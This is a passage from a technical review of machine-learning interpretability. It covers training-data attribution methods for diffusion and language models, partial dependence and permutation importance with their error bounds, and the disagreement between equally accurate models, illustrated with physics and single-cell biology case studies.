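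Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match, leaving only short pieces that occur in many programs. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind a competing method on snippets longer than 15 tokens.

Searches for similar records still work after such changes, but they support a weaker claim. Steerling-8B uses this approach to retrieve related passages, and *Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models* (2026) uses it to link generated MRI scans to representative training scans through shared image regions.

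Huang, Weng and Yang (2025), in *PXGen*, explain a whole model using *anchors*, which are examples that people can understand and that need not come from the training data. In their main demonstration, they passed each anchor through a VAE and measured how far its code lay from the distribution used for generation and how much the reconstruction differed from the original. Anchors with small values on both measures represent what the model can generate. They had trained the VAE only on handwritten zeros, but it also reconstructed some handwritten ones accurately. However well these images fit the model, they cannot have influenced it, because they were not in the training data.

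When the anchors come from the training data, retraining the model on the selected anchors can test the selection. Huang and colleagues retrained the VAE on only the most representative zeros. It generated images closer to the original model's than did a VAE retrained on the examples favoured by VAE-TracIn, an influence method. PXGen was also at least a hundred times faster. The retraining result shows that PXGen can summarise a training set well, but not that a particular generated zero depends on any of the selected ones.

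### Influence functions

The most direct way to test whether an output depends on a training record is to remove the record, retrain the model and compare the results. Testing every record this way would require one training run per record. An *influence function* instead uses a single trained model to estimate how removing a record would change the output.

Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss $L(\theta)$ over $n$ training examples, and let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on example $i$. Now give this example a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the new parameters $\theta_\epsilon$ minimise

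$$L(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla L(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\nabla\ell_i(\theta_\epsilon) = 0$. If $\epsilon$ is small, the parameters hardly move, and the first term is approximately $H(\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta)$. Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how the loss curves around its minimum. Writing $g_i$ for the gradient of $\ell_i$ at $\hat\theta$ gives

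$$\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\epsilon\,H^{-1}g_i$$

Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing it corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$. If $V$ is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of a sentence, and $g_V$ is its gradient, then removing the example changes $V$ by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\,g_V^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

A model with one parameter, $\theta$, illustrates the approximation's error. Let the data be 1, 2, 3 and 6, and let the loss on each number be half its squared distance from $\theta$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 3, and $H$ is 1. For the number 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing it changes the mean by −3/4, to 2.25. The true mean of the remaining numbers is 2. The prediction is off because removing a quarter of the data is too large a change for the approximation, and the error shrinks as the dataset grows.

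For a neural network, $H^{-1}$ is hard to compute. A network with 300 million weights has a Hessian with 9 × 10¹⁶ entries, which would take up about 360,000 terabytes, and inverting it would be harder still. Approximating the Hessian is risky because small errors can grow when it is inverted. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in another, so the inverses are 1 and 10,000. If an approximation adds 0.0001 to both curvatures, the first inverse barely changes, but the second falls to 5,000, which halves that direction's contribution to any influence estimate. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) add in *Prototype Language Models* that the derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss and training that reaches its minimum, and that neither assumption holds for current language models.

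### Random projections

*TRAK* (2023) makes the calculation smaller by compressing the gradients. It takes one or more trained models, computes a gradient for every training example, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it to $k$ numbers, and combines the results. Random projections are useful because they approximately preserve the scalar products between long vectors. In the form given in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), the score of example $i$ is

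$$\tau_i = \phi^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,q_i$$

where $\phi$ and $\phi_i$ are the shortened gradients for the output and the training example, $\Phi$ stacks the shortened gradients of all training examples, and $q_i$ depends on how badly the model fits example $i$. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ takes the place of the Hessian. With $k$ = 1,024 it has about a million entries, which a computer can invert easily. The random matrix itself would fill more than a terabyte for a network with 300 million weights, so the software generates it in blocks and never stores the whole.

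Compression also makes influential examples harder to distinguish from irrelevant ones. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK under simplifying assumptions and finds that shortening gradients from $d$ numbers to $k$ shrinks an example's influence on itself to about $k/d$ of its original size. The estimated influence of unrelated examples may shrink only to about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of its original size. If these rates held for the network with 300 million weights, an example's influence on itself would shrink about 290,000-fold and the irrelevant estimates perhaps only 540-fold. An influential example would therefore have to exceed the irrelevant ones by much more than a factor of 540 before compression to remain distinguishable afterwards.

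### What to measure in a diffusion model

Applying these methods to an image requires a number $V$ that represents the image. The training loss, the obvious choice for a diffusion model, can miss important changes. Suppose the correct noise value for one pixel is 0. The original model predicts 0.1, and a model retrained without some photograph predicts −0.1. Both have a squared error of 0.01, so the photograph appears to have had no influence, even though the two models push the pixel in opposite directions.

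Adaptations of TRAK have tried several alternatives. D-TRAK uses the squared size of the network's output. DAS starts from the difference between the noise predictions of the two models, which is 0.2 in the example, although its gradients still come from the loss. Liu, Serrà and colleagues define influence in a similar way for a wider range of diffusion models. They add noise to the generated image $\hat x$ and compare the directions $s$ in which the two models would denoise it:

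$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|s_\theta(\hat x_\sigma) - s_{\theta\setminus i}(\hat x_\sigma)\|^2\big]$$

Here $\hat x_\sigma$ is the image at noise level $\sigma$, and $\theta\setminus i$ is the parameters after retraining without example $i$. The method, TID, estimates this quantity from gradients without retraining. To keep the calculation manageable, it replaces the network's output with the sum of its entries, so a change that brightens one pixel and darkens another by the same amount has no effect on the estimate.

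A training example can also matter at some denoising steps and not at others, since composition forms early and texture forms late. For example, a training image that affects composition could have an influence of 3 early and 1 late, while one that affects texture could have 1 early and 3 late. Adding up the influence over all steps gives 4 for both, which hides when each image mattered most.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, try to keep this information. They give the network the same noisy image twice but change one part of the instruction, such as the shape. The difference between the two sets of activations reflects the changed part, and how this difference develops over the denoising steps forms a signature. The method, CADT, then looks for training images whose signatures match that of the generated image.

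One test of CADT used a model trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, which was then asked for red triangles. Of the ten training images that CADT ranked highest for shape, 92% were triangles, compared with 37% for DAS and 34% for TRAK, but picking images by their shape labels would have scored 100%. The test shows that CADT can find images with the right shape or colour, but not that removing these images from the training data would change the red triangle the model generates.

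### The linear datamodelling score

A stricter test compares attribution scores with what happens after retraining. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the *linear datamodelling score* (LDS) for this. Researchers draw several random subsets of the training data, train a new model on each, and measure a chosen quantity for the output under study. They then predict this quantity for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements.

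Take four subsets whose attribution scores add up to 2, 5, 7 and 9. The four retrained models give measurements of 0.10, 0.16, 0.12 and 0.20. The predicted order is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the actual order is 1, 3, 2, 4. The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the sum of their squared differences is 2, and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4(4^2-1)} = 0.8$$

Random predictions would score at least 0.8 one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible orders of four subsets reach that score. A reliable LDS therefore needs many more subsets, each with its own training run. For diffusion models, Zhao and colleagues also use the training loss as the measured quantity. A method can then achieve a high LDS by predicting changes in the loss, even if these are a poor guide to changes in the image.

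Zhao and colleagues use the LDS to test a method that needs no access to the model. It compares patches of the generated image with patches of the training images, using the weights from Kamb and Ganguli's analytic account of diffusion models. They report that it scores close to gradient-based methods, which suggests that resemblance between patches is sometimes a good guide to influence. But because the method uses only images, it would give the same attribution for an image whichever model had generated it.

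### Unlearning the output

*Unlearning* methods trace a generated image to its training data by fine-tuning a copy of the model until it can no longer reconstruct that image, then measuring which training images it has also become worse at reconstructing. This takes one fine-tuning run per output, whereas removing each training record in turn and checking how the output changes takes one retraining run per record.

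Serrà and colleagues developed a version called MUCS. While raising the loss on the generated image, they continue to train on the original data, so that the copy does not forget everything else. They stop when the loss approaches that of an untrained network. Each training image then receives the score

$$\frac{L_2 - L_1}{L_2 + L_1}$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are its losses before and after unlearning, averaged in this form over 100 combinations of noise level and random noise. An increase from 0.10 to 0.15 scores 0.2, while an increase from 0.50 to 0.55 scores only 0.05, because the second image was already hard to reconstruct. The last steps of denoising are left out, since they affect only fine details.

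Attribution is meant to find how training images affect an output, but MUCS measures the effect in the opposite direction. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish that a training image caused the output. They rely on other researchers' earlier experiments, which found that the two effects are correlated, and on their own retraining test. *GUDA* (2026) measures the effect of training images on the output more directly, by unlearning a whole group of images to approximate a model retrained without them. The result applies to the group as a whole, such as all the works of one artist, and does not rank the images within it.

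### Current scores and their cost

Serrà and colleagues' test relies on diffusion models often generating nearly the same image from the same random noise, even after retraining on different data. They generated 20 images and removed the 2% of the training data that a method ranked most influential for each, up to 40% in total. They then retrained the model from scratch and generated the images again from the same noise. As a control, they did the same after removing an equal amount of data at random. The AUC is the probability that an image from the control model resembles its original more than an image from the model retrained without the top-ranked data does, so 0.5 means that the method did no better than chance.

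Liu, Serrà and colleagues used this design with small diffusion models. Their results below are averages over four similarity measures and six runs. CLIP and DINO simply retrieve similar images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO similarity | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
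| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

On small pictures of objects (CIFAR-10) and on paintings (ArtBench-10), the best methods far outperform similarity search. On photographs with captions (MS-COCO), the advantage mostly disappears. TID has the highest score there, 0.783 (standard error 0.020), but similarity search with DINO reaches 0.731 (standard error 0.027). Several people worked on both MUCS and TID, so an independent comparison would be useful.

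As the one-pixel example would suggest, the choice of quantity affects the results. Replacing the summed output in TID with the training loss lowered its AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.835 to 0.757. Adding different noise to each image, instead of the same noise to all, lowered the AUC to 0.758. MUCS lost 19% on MS-COCO after a similar change.

TID and MUCS must go through the training data again for every output. TIDE avoids this with a small network trained to predict TID's rankings from the diffusion model's activations. The network represents each image as a short vector, and the training images' vectors need to be computed only once. Attributing an output then takes milliseconds, less time than generating it, and uses 10,000 to 100,000 times less compute than TID. The network works only for the model and dataset it was trained on.

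Checking the methods takes more computation than running them. Testing seven methods and a random control, with six runs each, requires 48 retrained models for every dataset. This is feasible for images of 32×32 or 64×64 pixels but hardly for a commercial image generator. The test is also coarse, because 2% of CIFAR-10's training data is 1,000 images. A good score shows that those images matter as a group, but not that the top-ranked image does.

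### Influence in language models

Language models have more parameters and far more training data. To make the Hessian manageable, researchers often treat each layer separately and approximate its part of the Hessian with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries, while the two small matrices have a million each. TID uses this kind of approximation. Grosse and colleagues (2023) used a refined version, EK-FAC, to estimate influence in large language models.

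Even then, estimating influence requires computing a gradient for every training passage considered, which takes too much computation for trillions of tokens. The estimates may also have a narrower meaning than users expect. Ley and colleagues cite Bae and colleagues (2022), who found that influence functions can predict a trained network's response to a small local change better than they predict the result of full retraining.

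Ley and colleagues propose designing the model to make attribution easier. Their language model, PRISM, has a bank of learned vectors called *prototypes*. For each token it predicts, the model selects the few prototypes most similar to its hidden state and splits the hidden state into these prototypes and a remainder. Each selected prototype contributes separately to the logits, as the concepts do in Steerling-8B, but the prototypes are not named in advance. Training pulls each prototype towards hidden states from real text, and those hidden states towards prototypes. A user can therefore look up training passages in which the same prototype is active.

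In one example, the model had to complete a question about what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb. Reducing the activation of a prototype for colours and raising the activations of two prototypes for electricity and heat changed the answer from "white light" to "heat". Passages in which the electricity and heat prototypes were active explained how a filament heats up. The change in activations caused the change in the answer, but the passages only illustrate the prototypes, because nobody retrained the model without those passages.

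PRISM also gives a more specific estimate by applying an influence function to the prototypes alone. A training passage can change only the prototypes it activated, so the program stores a short record of these for each position and doesn't have to recompute the passage's gradient. In a model with 124 million parameters trained on simple stories, this was 470 times faster than EK-FAC. Training with prototypes also made the relevant curvature matrix easier to invert. The ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, which limits how much errors can grow, fell from about 62 million to 456.

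The evidence for accuracy is weaker. Ley and colleagues compared PRISM's rankings with those of EK-FAC for five prompts and found substantial overlap, but EK-FAC is itself an estimate, and they do not treat it as the truth. They leave retraining tests to future work. PRISM's calculation also holds the rest of the network fixed, whereas removing a passage before training could change which prototypes a prompt activates. The design reduces capability only slightly. With 1.6 billion parameters and the same amount of training text, PRISM matched an ordinary model when trained on one collection of web text (49.0% against 48.9% on seven benchmarks) and fell 2.4 points behind when trained on another.

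### Why single records are hard to trace

In Serrà and colleagues' control condition, removing up to 40% of the training images at random left the generated images strikingly similar. Other records can replace most records. Suppose a generator can draw a certain logo if its training data contain either of two nearly identical pictures. Removing either one changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, although removing both makes the logo disappear. The LDS cannot describe this case either, because it adds up scores. Each picture is worth 1 alone, so the sum would be 2, but the two together are also worth only 1. A royalty scheme based on removing one record at a time would pay neither photographer, and a scheme based on groups would still need a rule for dividing the money between them.

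Random variation between training runs makes small influences hard to measure. Two language models trained on the same data differ because of their starting weights and the order of the examples. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.1 on some measure, and removing a document changes the measure by 0.01. To measure the change with a standard error of 0.005, researchers would have to train 800 models with the document and 800 without it. Ley and colleagues warn that estimates from a single model can confuse this variation with the effect of an example. They also distinguish explaining one trained network from predicting what training would produce on average. For example, a document could strongly affect the model in one run because it came last, but have little effect in most other runs.

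Attribution methods also differ in which training records they rank highest. Serrà and colleagues found that almost no method shared more than 35% of its top-ranked records with another. Combining several methods raised the AUC on MS-COCO from 0.757 to 0.801 but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 0.897 to 0.834. A method's list of individual training images is therefore much less certain than its AUC might suggest.

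Finally, few developers of large models publish their training data. OLMoTrace would work for any language model, but when the data is private, only the company that holds it can run the tool, and outsiders can't check the result. The photographer can compare the model's lighthouse with her own picture and may find a close match. But she can't see how many similar pictures the model learned from, so she can't judge whether it would have drawn the same lighthouse without hers.

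## From explaining a model to explaining its data

A scientist who trains a model on measurements usually wants to learn about the process that produced them. An explanation can describe the model perfectly and still be wrong about that process. Suppose that a cell's response to a drug, $y$, depends on the expression of one gene, $x_1$:

$$y = 2x_1 + \varepsilon$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ and the gene's expression both have mean 0 and variance 1. A second gene has no effect on the response, but its expression is nearly equal to the first gene's: $x_2 = x_1 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is random with a standard deviation of 0.01.

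A model that has learned $\hat f = x_1 + x_2$ predicts almost as well as the true formula, with a mean squared error of 1.0001 compared with 1. We would need about 160,000 test cells for this difference to reach twice its standard error.

A faithful explanation of the model is that raising either gene by 1 raises the prediction by 1. In the cell, raising the first gene by 1 raises the response by 2, and raising the second does nothing. A laboratory that activated the second gene to improve the response would fail, even though the explanation of the model was correct.

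### Partial dependence and permutation importance

A *partial dependence plot* shows how a model's average prediction varies with one feature. For each value $x$ of that feature, it fills in the other features many times and averages the predictions:

$$PD(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat f(x, \tilde X_C)\big]$$

Here $\tilde X_C$ stands for the filled-in values, which can be marginal or conditional, as with Shapley values. *Permutation feature importance* measures how much the model's loss rises when random values replace the feature itself:

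$$PFI = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(\tilde X_S, X_C))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(X))\big]$$

$L$ is the loss, $\tilde X_S$ is the replaced feature and $X_C$ contains the others.

Both methods describe the fitted function $\hat f$. In *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) propose treating their results as estimates of the same plot or importance computed for the true function $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, which belongs to the data-generating process. In practice nobody knows $f$, but in the gene example we can calculate both.

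| | Gene 1, truth | Gene 1, model | Gene 2, truth | Gene 2, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the plot, marginal | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slope of the plot, conditional | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Importance, marginal | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Importance, conditional | about 0 | about 0 | 0 | about 0 |

The marginal estimates are wrong because filling in values this way creates unrealistic inputs, here cells in which the two genes have very different values. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) warns that permutation methods can be highly misleading for this reason when features depend on each other.

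With conditional filling-in, the model's result matches the truth, but only about an association, as with conditional Shapley values. The conditional importance of both genes is close to zero because either can replace the other in prediction, but this doesn't show which gene matters to the cell.

### How far the estimates can be off

Even an estimate of an association has errors. Molnar and colleagues split the expected squared error of a partial dependence plot at any point into two terms:

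$$\mathbb{E}_F\big[(PD_f - PD_{\hat f})^2\big] = \big(PD_f - \mathbb{E}_F[PD_{\hat f}]\big)^2 + \mathbb{V}_F\big[PD_{\hat f}\big]$$

$F$ is the distribution of models that the same training method would produce from different data samples. The first term is the squared bias, the distance between the truth and the average model. The second is the variance across fitted models. Averaging over a limited number of filled-in values adds a further error, which shrinks as the number grows.

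An interval computed from a single model covers only this last error, so Molnar and colleagues recommend fitting the model about 15 times on resampled data and averaging the results. The refits share many records and therefore resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would. To compensate, they borrow a correction from work on estimating prediction error:

$$\hat{\mathbb{V}} = \left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)s^2$$

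where $m$ is the number of refits, $s^2$ the variance among their results, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of training and test records. If 15 refits have a standard deviation of 0.2 and each trains on 63.2% of the data, the 95% interval extends 0.35 to either side of the average. Without the correction it would extend only 0.11.

In simulations, uncorrected 95% intervals for partial dependence contained the correct value in only 33–59% of cases, depending on the model and the data. The correction raised this to 80–98%. For permutation importance, coverage rose from 21–68% to 59–99%, so some of the corrected intervals were still much too narrow.

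Molnar and colleagues also applied the method to the records of 918 people, using random forests to predict heart disease. A single forest and the average over 15 refits both gave high importance to the type of chest pain and the slope of one segment of the heart's electrical trace, and only these two features had intervals that excluded zero. The next most important features were cholesterol and the resting trace in the single forest, but sex and a change in the trace during exercise in the average. The single forest's plot for age also had a bump around 50 that was smoother in the average, so the bump came partly from fitting a single model.

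These intervals leave out bias. The "correct value" in the simulations was the average over models from the same training method, not the value for the true function. This matters in the gene example if the researcher uses ridge regression, a linear method that penalises the sum of the squared weights. The penalty is 2 for weights of 1 and 1 but 4 for the true weights of 2 and 0, so ridge regression will choose weights close to 1 and 1 on almost every sample. The marginal plot for the second gene will then have a narrow interval around the wrong slope.

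Molnar and colleagues prove that a partial dependence plot is unbiased if the training method is unbiased. For permutation importance, they prove this only when a feature's replacement values are drawn conditionally on the other features and the loss is squared error. They concede that researchers can hardly test for bias, and many training methods are designed to introduce some because it improves prediction.

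### Questions that a model can answer

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, start from a question about the world and ask whether even a perfect model could answer it. In their example, the question is how Portuguese school students' grades in mathematics, $Y$, relate to their grades in Portuguese, $X_p$. They first express this as the expected mathematics grade for a given Portuguese grade, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p]$.

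A model that minimised the squared error perfectly would output $m(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, the expected grade given all the recorded features, such as age and parents' education. Averaging over the features other than the Portuguese grade gives the answer:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p] = \mathbb{E}\big[m(X) \mid X_p\big]$$

The right-hand side is the conditional partial dependence plot, so the question can be answered if the researcher knows how the other features vary with the Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues also require that a small change in the model change the answer only slightly, because real models are never perfect. The last two steps are to estimate the answer from the available data and calculate its uncertainty.

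A neural network using all the features had a squared error of 8.9 on test data, while a linear model using only the Portuguese grade had 16.0. The network's plot showed mathematics grades rising with Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 on a scale from 0 to 20. Few students had grades outside this range, and the intervals there were wide.

This doesn't require interpreting the network's weights. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that single weights or units generally don't correspond to anything in the world, but that the model as a whole can still represent the world. They accept that a model with meaningful parts is better where one can be built, but they object to insisting on one that describes the phenomenon badly.

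Whether extra Portuguese lessons would improve a student's mathematics is a causal question, and $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ alone does not answer it. A marginal partial dependence plot gives the causal effect of a feature if the model predicts optimally and the other features satisfy the *backdoor criterion*. Roughly, the other features must account for every common cause of the feature and the outcome, and none of them can be an effect of the feature. In the gene example, the true function's marginal slopes of 2 and 0 are the causal effects, but a model has little chance of learning them because the two genes almost never differ in the data.

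This theory covers models that predict an outcome from features. For models that learn the distribution of the data without an outcome, as most generative models do, Freiesleben and colleagues say there is no established counterpart to the perfect predictor. Part of the argument still applies, because a generative model that matched the distribution exactly would correctly answer any question about the distribution of observed features, such as which genes vary together. Answering questions about its latent variables would still require the identifiability assumptions discussed earlier.

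### Equally accurate models that disagree

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The procedure returns an arbitrary one of them. In the gene example, $2x_1$, $x_1 + x_2$ and $3x_1 - x_2$ make nearly the same predictions on real cells, but for an engineered cell with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, they predict 2, 1 and 3.

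Underspecification is a milder problem than rotation in factor analysis, because enough cells would show that $x_1 + x_2$ is wrong, whereas no amount of the same data can distinguish rotated Gaussian factors. With a realistic number of cells, however, the researcher is in much the same position in both cases.

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) measured how much the explanations of such models differ. They also reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME, mainly in business research, and judged that 42.5% treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data. The share was 16.1% in leading journals.

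To test this practice, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 records each, using known formulas to generate the outcomes. The datasets differed in the number of features, the correlation between them, and the number of squared terms and interactions in the formula. For each dataset, they took the ten best models, whose test accuracies were within three percentage points of one another, and ranked the features by their average absolute Shapley value.

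A feature's highest and lowest ranks typically differed by about 10% of the number of features, or two places in a ranking of 20. Some features varied much more. In one dataset, a feature ranked first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another.

Wang and colleagues also compared explanations of the best models with the true formulas. A direction score measured how often an explanation correctly indicated whether the outcome would rise or fall with a feature. A strength score measured the rank correlation between the explanation's ranking of the features and the true ranking. Both scores were high on average, but in the worst datasets SHAP's strength score fell to about 0.5, and LIME's direction score also fell to about 0.5, which is close to guessing.

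Among the properties of the data, correlated features were the main cause of the errors. More accurate models had better explanations, and a gain of five percentage points in accuracy went with a rise of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction score. Averaging SHAP explanations over the ten models improved their direction but did not eliminate the bad cases.

Both scores require the true formula, which is unknown for real data, so Wang and colleagues looked for a warning sign that doesn't need it. They calculated how well the ten models agreed with one another in their explanations and in their predictions, and correlated this agreement with the two scores across the datasets.

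| Method and type of agreement | Correlation with direction score | Correlation with strength score |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, explanations | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| SHAP, predictions | 0.344 | 0.088 |
| LIME, explanations | 0.217 | 0.695 |
| LIME, predictions | 0.131 | 0.023 |

If equally accurate models rank the features differently, the ranking is probably unreliable. Agreement between the models' predictions is little evidence that the ranking is reliable. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) cites a similar result by Brunet and colleagues, who found that disagreement between predictions does not reliably indicate disagreement between explanations.

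In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) found that the amount of disagreement depends on how the models are tuned and how disagreement is measured. Wang and colleagues obtained the true ranking by applying Shapley values to the true formula, so for SHAP, their strength score tests whether the model has learned the right function, not whether Shapley values are the right measure of importance.

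Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should use these explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. Those other methods are still needed when several models agree, since ten ridge regressions would all agree about the second gene.

### A procedure for combining the tools

No single check catches every error described here, but a researcher can combine several.

| Step | Error it can catch |
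|---|---|
| State the question and the causal assumptions | Reading an association as an effect |
| Fit several accurate models with different methods, random seeds and samples | Taking an arbitrary model for the only one that fits |
| Explain each model and test the explanation by intervening on the model | An unfaithful explanation |
| Keep what the explanations share | A finding that depends on the choice of model |
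| Repeat the analysis on simulated data with a planted answer | A bias that all the models share |
| Test the remaining claim by experiment | A false assumption about the world, such as a missing common cause |

In the gene example, a researcher might assume that both genes could affect the response and that the laboratory measured all the cells in the same way. A ridge regression, a lasso and a neural network would probably assign the two genes different relative importance. In all three models, however, the pair predicts the response, so the researcher should drop any claim about one gene alone.

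If all the models divided the credit equally, the researcher could still detect the problem by using a planted answer. The researcher keeps the real measurements of both genes, which preserves the correlation that causes the error. They then replace the real responses with simulated ones that depend only on the first gene and repeat the whole analysis. If the second gene again gets half the credit, the method cannot separate these two genes, and its result on the real responses is no evidence that both matter. For a generative model, the researcher could simulate cells without distinct groups and check whether the latent space still shows a cluster.

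The simulation contains only what the researcher put into it, so it cannot reveal a batch effect or a common cause that nobody thought of, but an experiment can. The laboratory could suppress the second gene in some randomly chosen cells and compare their response with that of the rest. It should also measure the first gene's activity afterwards, because if that fell too, a weaker response would not show that the second gene acts on the response directly. Shifting the tint of every photograph by a fixed formula in the dermatology audit was a similar experiment, but on the classifiers rather than the disease.

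### Corner order in an array of atoms

Physicists have used a VAE to look for patterns in an array of *Rydberg atoms*, which a laser can raise to a very high energy level. An excited atom makes its neighbours hard to excite, so the array can settle into regular arrangements such as a checkerboard. The arrangement depends on the atoms' spacing and the laser's *detuning*, which sets the energy gap between the ground and excited states. A measurement gives a snapshot of which state each atom is in.

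de Schoulepnikoff, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering quantum phenomena with Interpretable Machine Learning*, trained a VAE on snapshots from an earlier experiment without telling it which arrangement each one belonged to. The decoder predicts the atoms one at a time, using the same chain rule as a language model. After training, only two latent variables carried information. One separated most of the known arrangements. The other picked out a further known arrangement, the striated phase, and also showed an unexpected cluster within a region where physicists had expected the atoms to order along the edges.

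To find out what the cluster represented, the researchers examined the decoder's probabilities at different points in latent space. These suggested that order appears first at the corners of the array, then along the edges and finally in the interior. They then used symbolic regression to find a formula that is positive for snapshots from the cluster and negative for snapshots from the surrounding edge-ordered region:

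$$f = x_1x_4 + 2x_2x_3$$

Here $x_1$ is the state of a corner atom, $x_4$ is the state of the atom opposite it, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the states of the adjacent atoms. If the two states are coded as 1 and −1, $f$ is largest when the atoms in each pair are in the same state. The formula was also positive in two arrangements that span the whole array, so the researchers subtracted a measure of order along the edges and in the interior, and the result singled out the new region.

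In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) distinguish between verifying that a model has learned a concept the researcher already has in mind and discovering a new one, and note that verifying is usually easy. The latent variables passed this easier kind of test, since they recovered arrangements that physicists already knew.

The corner order has weaker support. Its formula uses only the raw snapshots, so it can be calculated without the VAE, and it shows that the pattern is in the snapshots and not just in the latent space. But the labels for the symbolic regression came from the VAE's cluster, and the researchers left out points near the cluster's boundary. They also limited the search to corner atoms after seeing the decoder's probabilities. The formula therefore summarizes the cluster but does not independently confirm it.

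de Schoulepnikoff and colleagues add a physical argument. Order in these arrays is known to start at the boundary, and the corners are where the boundary has the greatest influence. This makes the finding plausible, but it also suggests that the pattern may depend on the size of the array, and an infinite array would have no corners at all. The same method found an unexpected regime in another quantum system, the cluster Ising model, and there the researchers themselves attribute it to the system's finite size and its boundaries. New snapshots from arrays of several sizes, with the formula fixed in advance, would test whether the corner order recurs and how it changes with size.

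### Gene regulation in single-cell models

Biologists can check a finding against cells in which someone has changed a gene. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) does this for Geneformer, one of the two networks it studies. Other researchers had trained both Geneformer and the second network, scGPT, on the gene expression of single cells. The study trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activations to extract features, and then tested two different things about them.

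In one test of the network, the researchers took 50 features with biological annotations and set them to zero, one at a time, in one of Geneformer's middle layers. They then let the remaining layers run and measured how the output changed in 200 cells. For each feature, they divided the average change for its target genes by the average change for all other genes. If the outputs changed by 0.6 for the target genes and 0.1 for the others, the ratio would be 6. A high ratio shows that Geneformer uses the feature specifically for those genes, but the cell might not work the same way.

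The other test compares the features with experiments on real cells. The experiments used CRISPRi, a form of CRISPR that suppresses a chosen gene without cutting the DNA, to target 100 genes. Of these, 48 encode *transcription factors*, proteins that control the activity of other genes, with targets listed in a database called TRRUST. For each suppressed gene, the researchers ran 20 of the altered cells through Geneformer and identified the features that responded differently than in control cells. They then checked whether the genes most strongly associated with these features included more of the transcription factor's known targets than would be expected in a random set of the same size.

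The features contained organised biological knowledge but little about how genes regulate each other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports a similar limit for attention patterns, which reflected genes that vary together and gave no unique information about regulation. This is the problem of the two correlated genes on a larger scale. Two genes controlled by the same transcription factor rise and fall together, so a network can predict one from the other without representing that factor.

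The negative result has several possible explanations. Geneformer may not represent regulation, or it may represent it in a form the sparse autoencoder missed or in a layer the test did not examine. Twenty cells per gene may also be too few to detect small responses, and TRRUST lists only known targets.

A positive result would have been ambiguous too. The altered cells' expression profiles already include the effects of suppressing the gene, so a feature could respond to changes in the target genes' expression even if the network had learned nothing about what controls them. A stricter test would start with the profile of an unaltered cell, lower only the transcription factor in the input, and compare the network's predicted changes in other genes with those CRISPRi produces in real cells.
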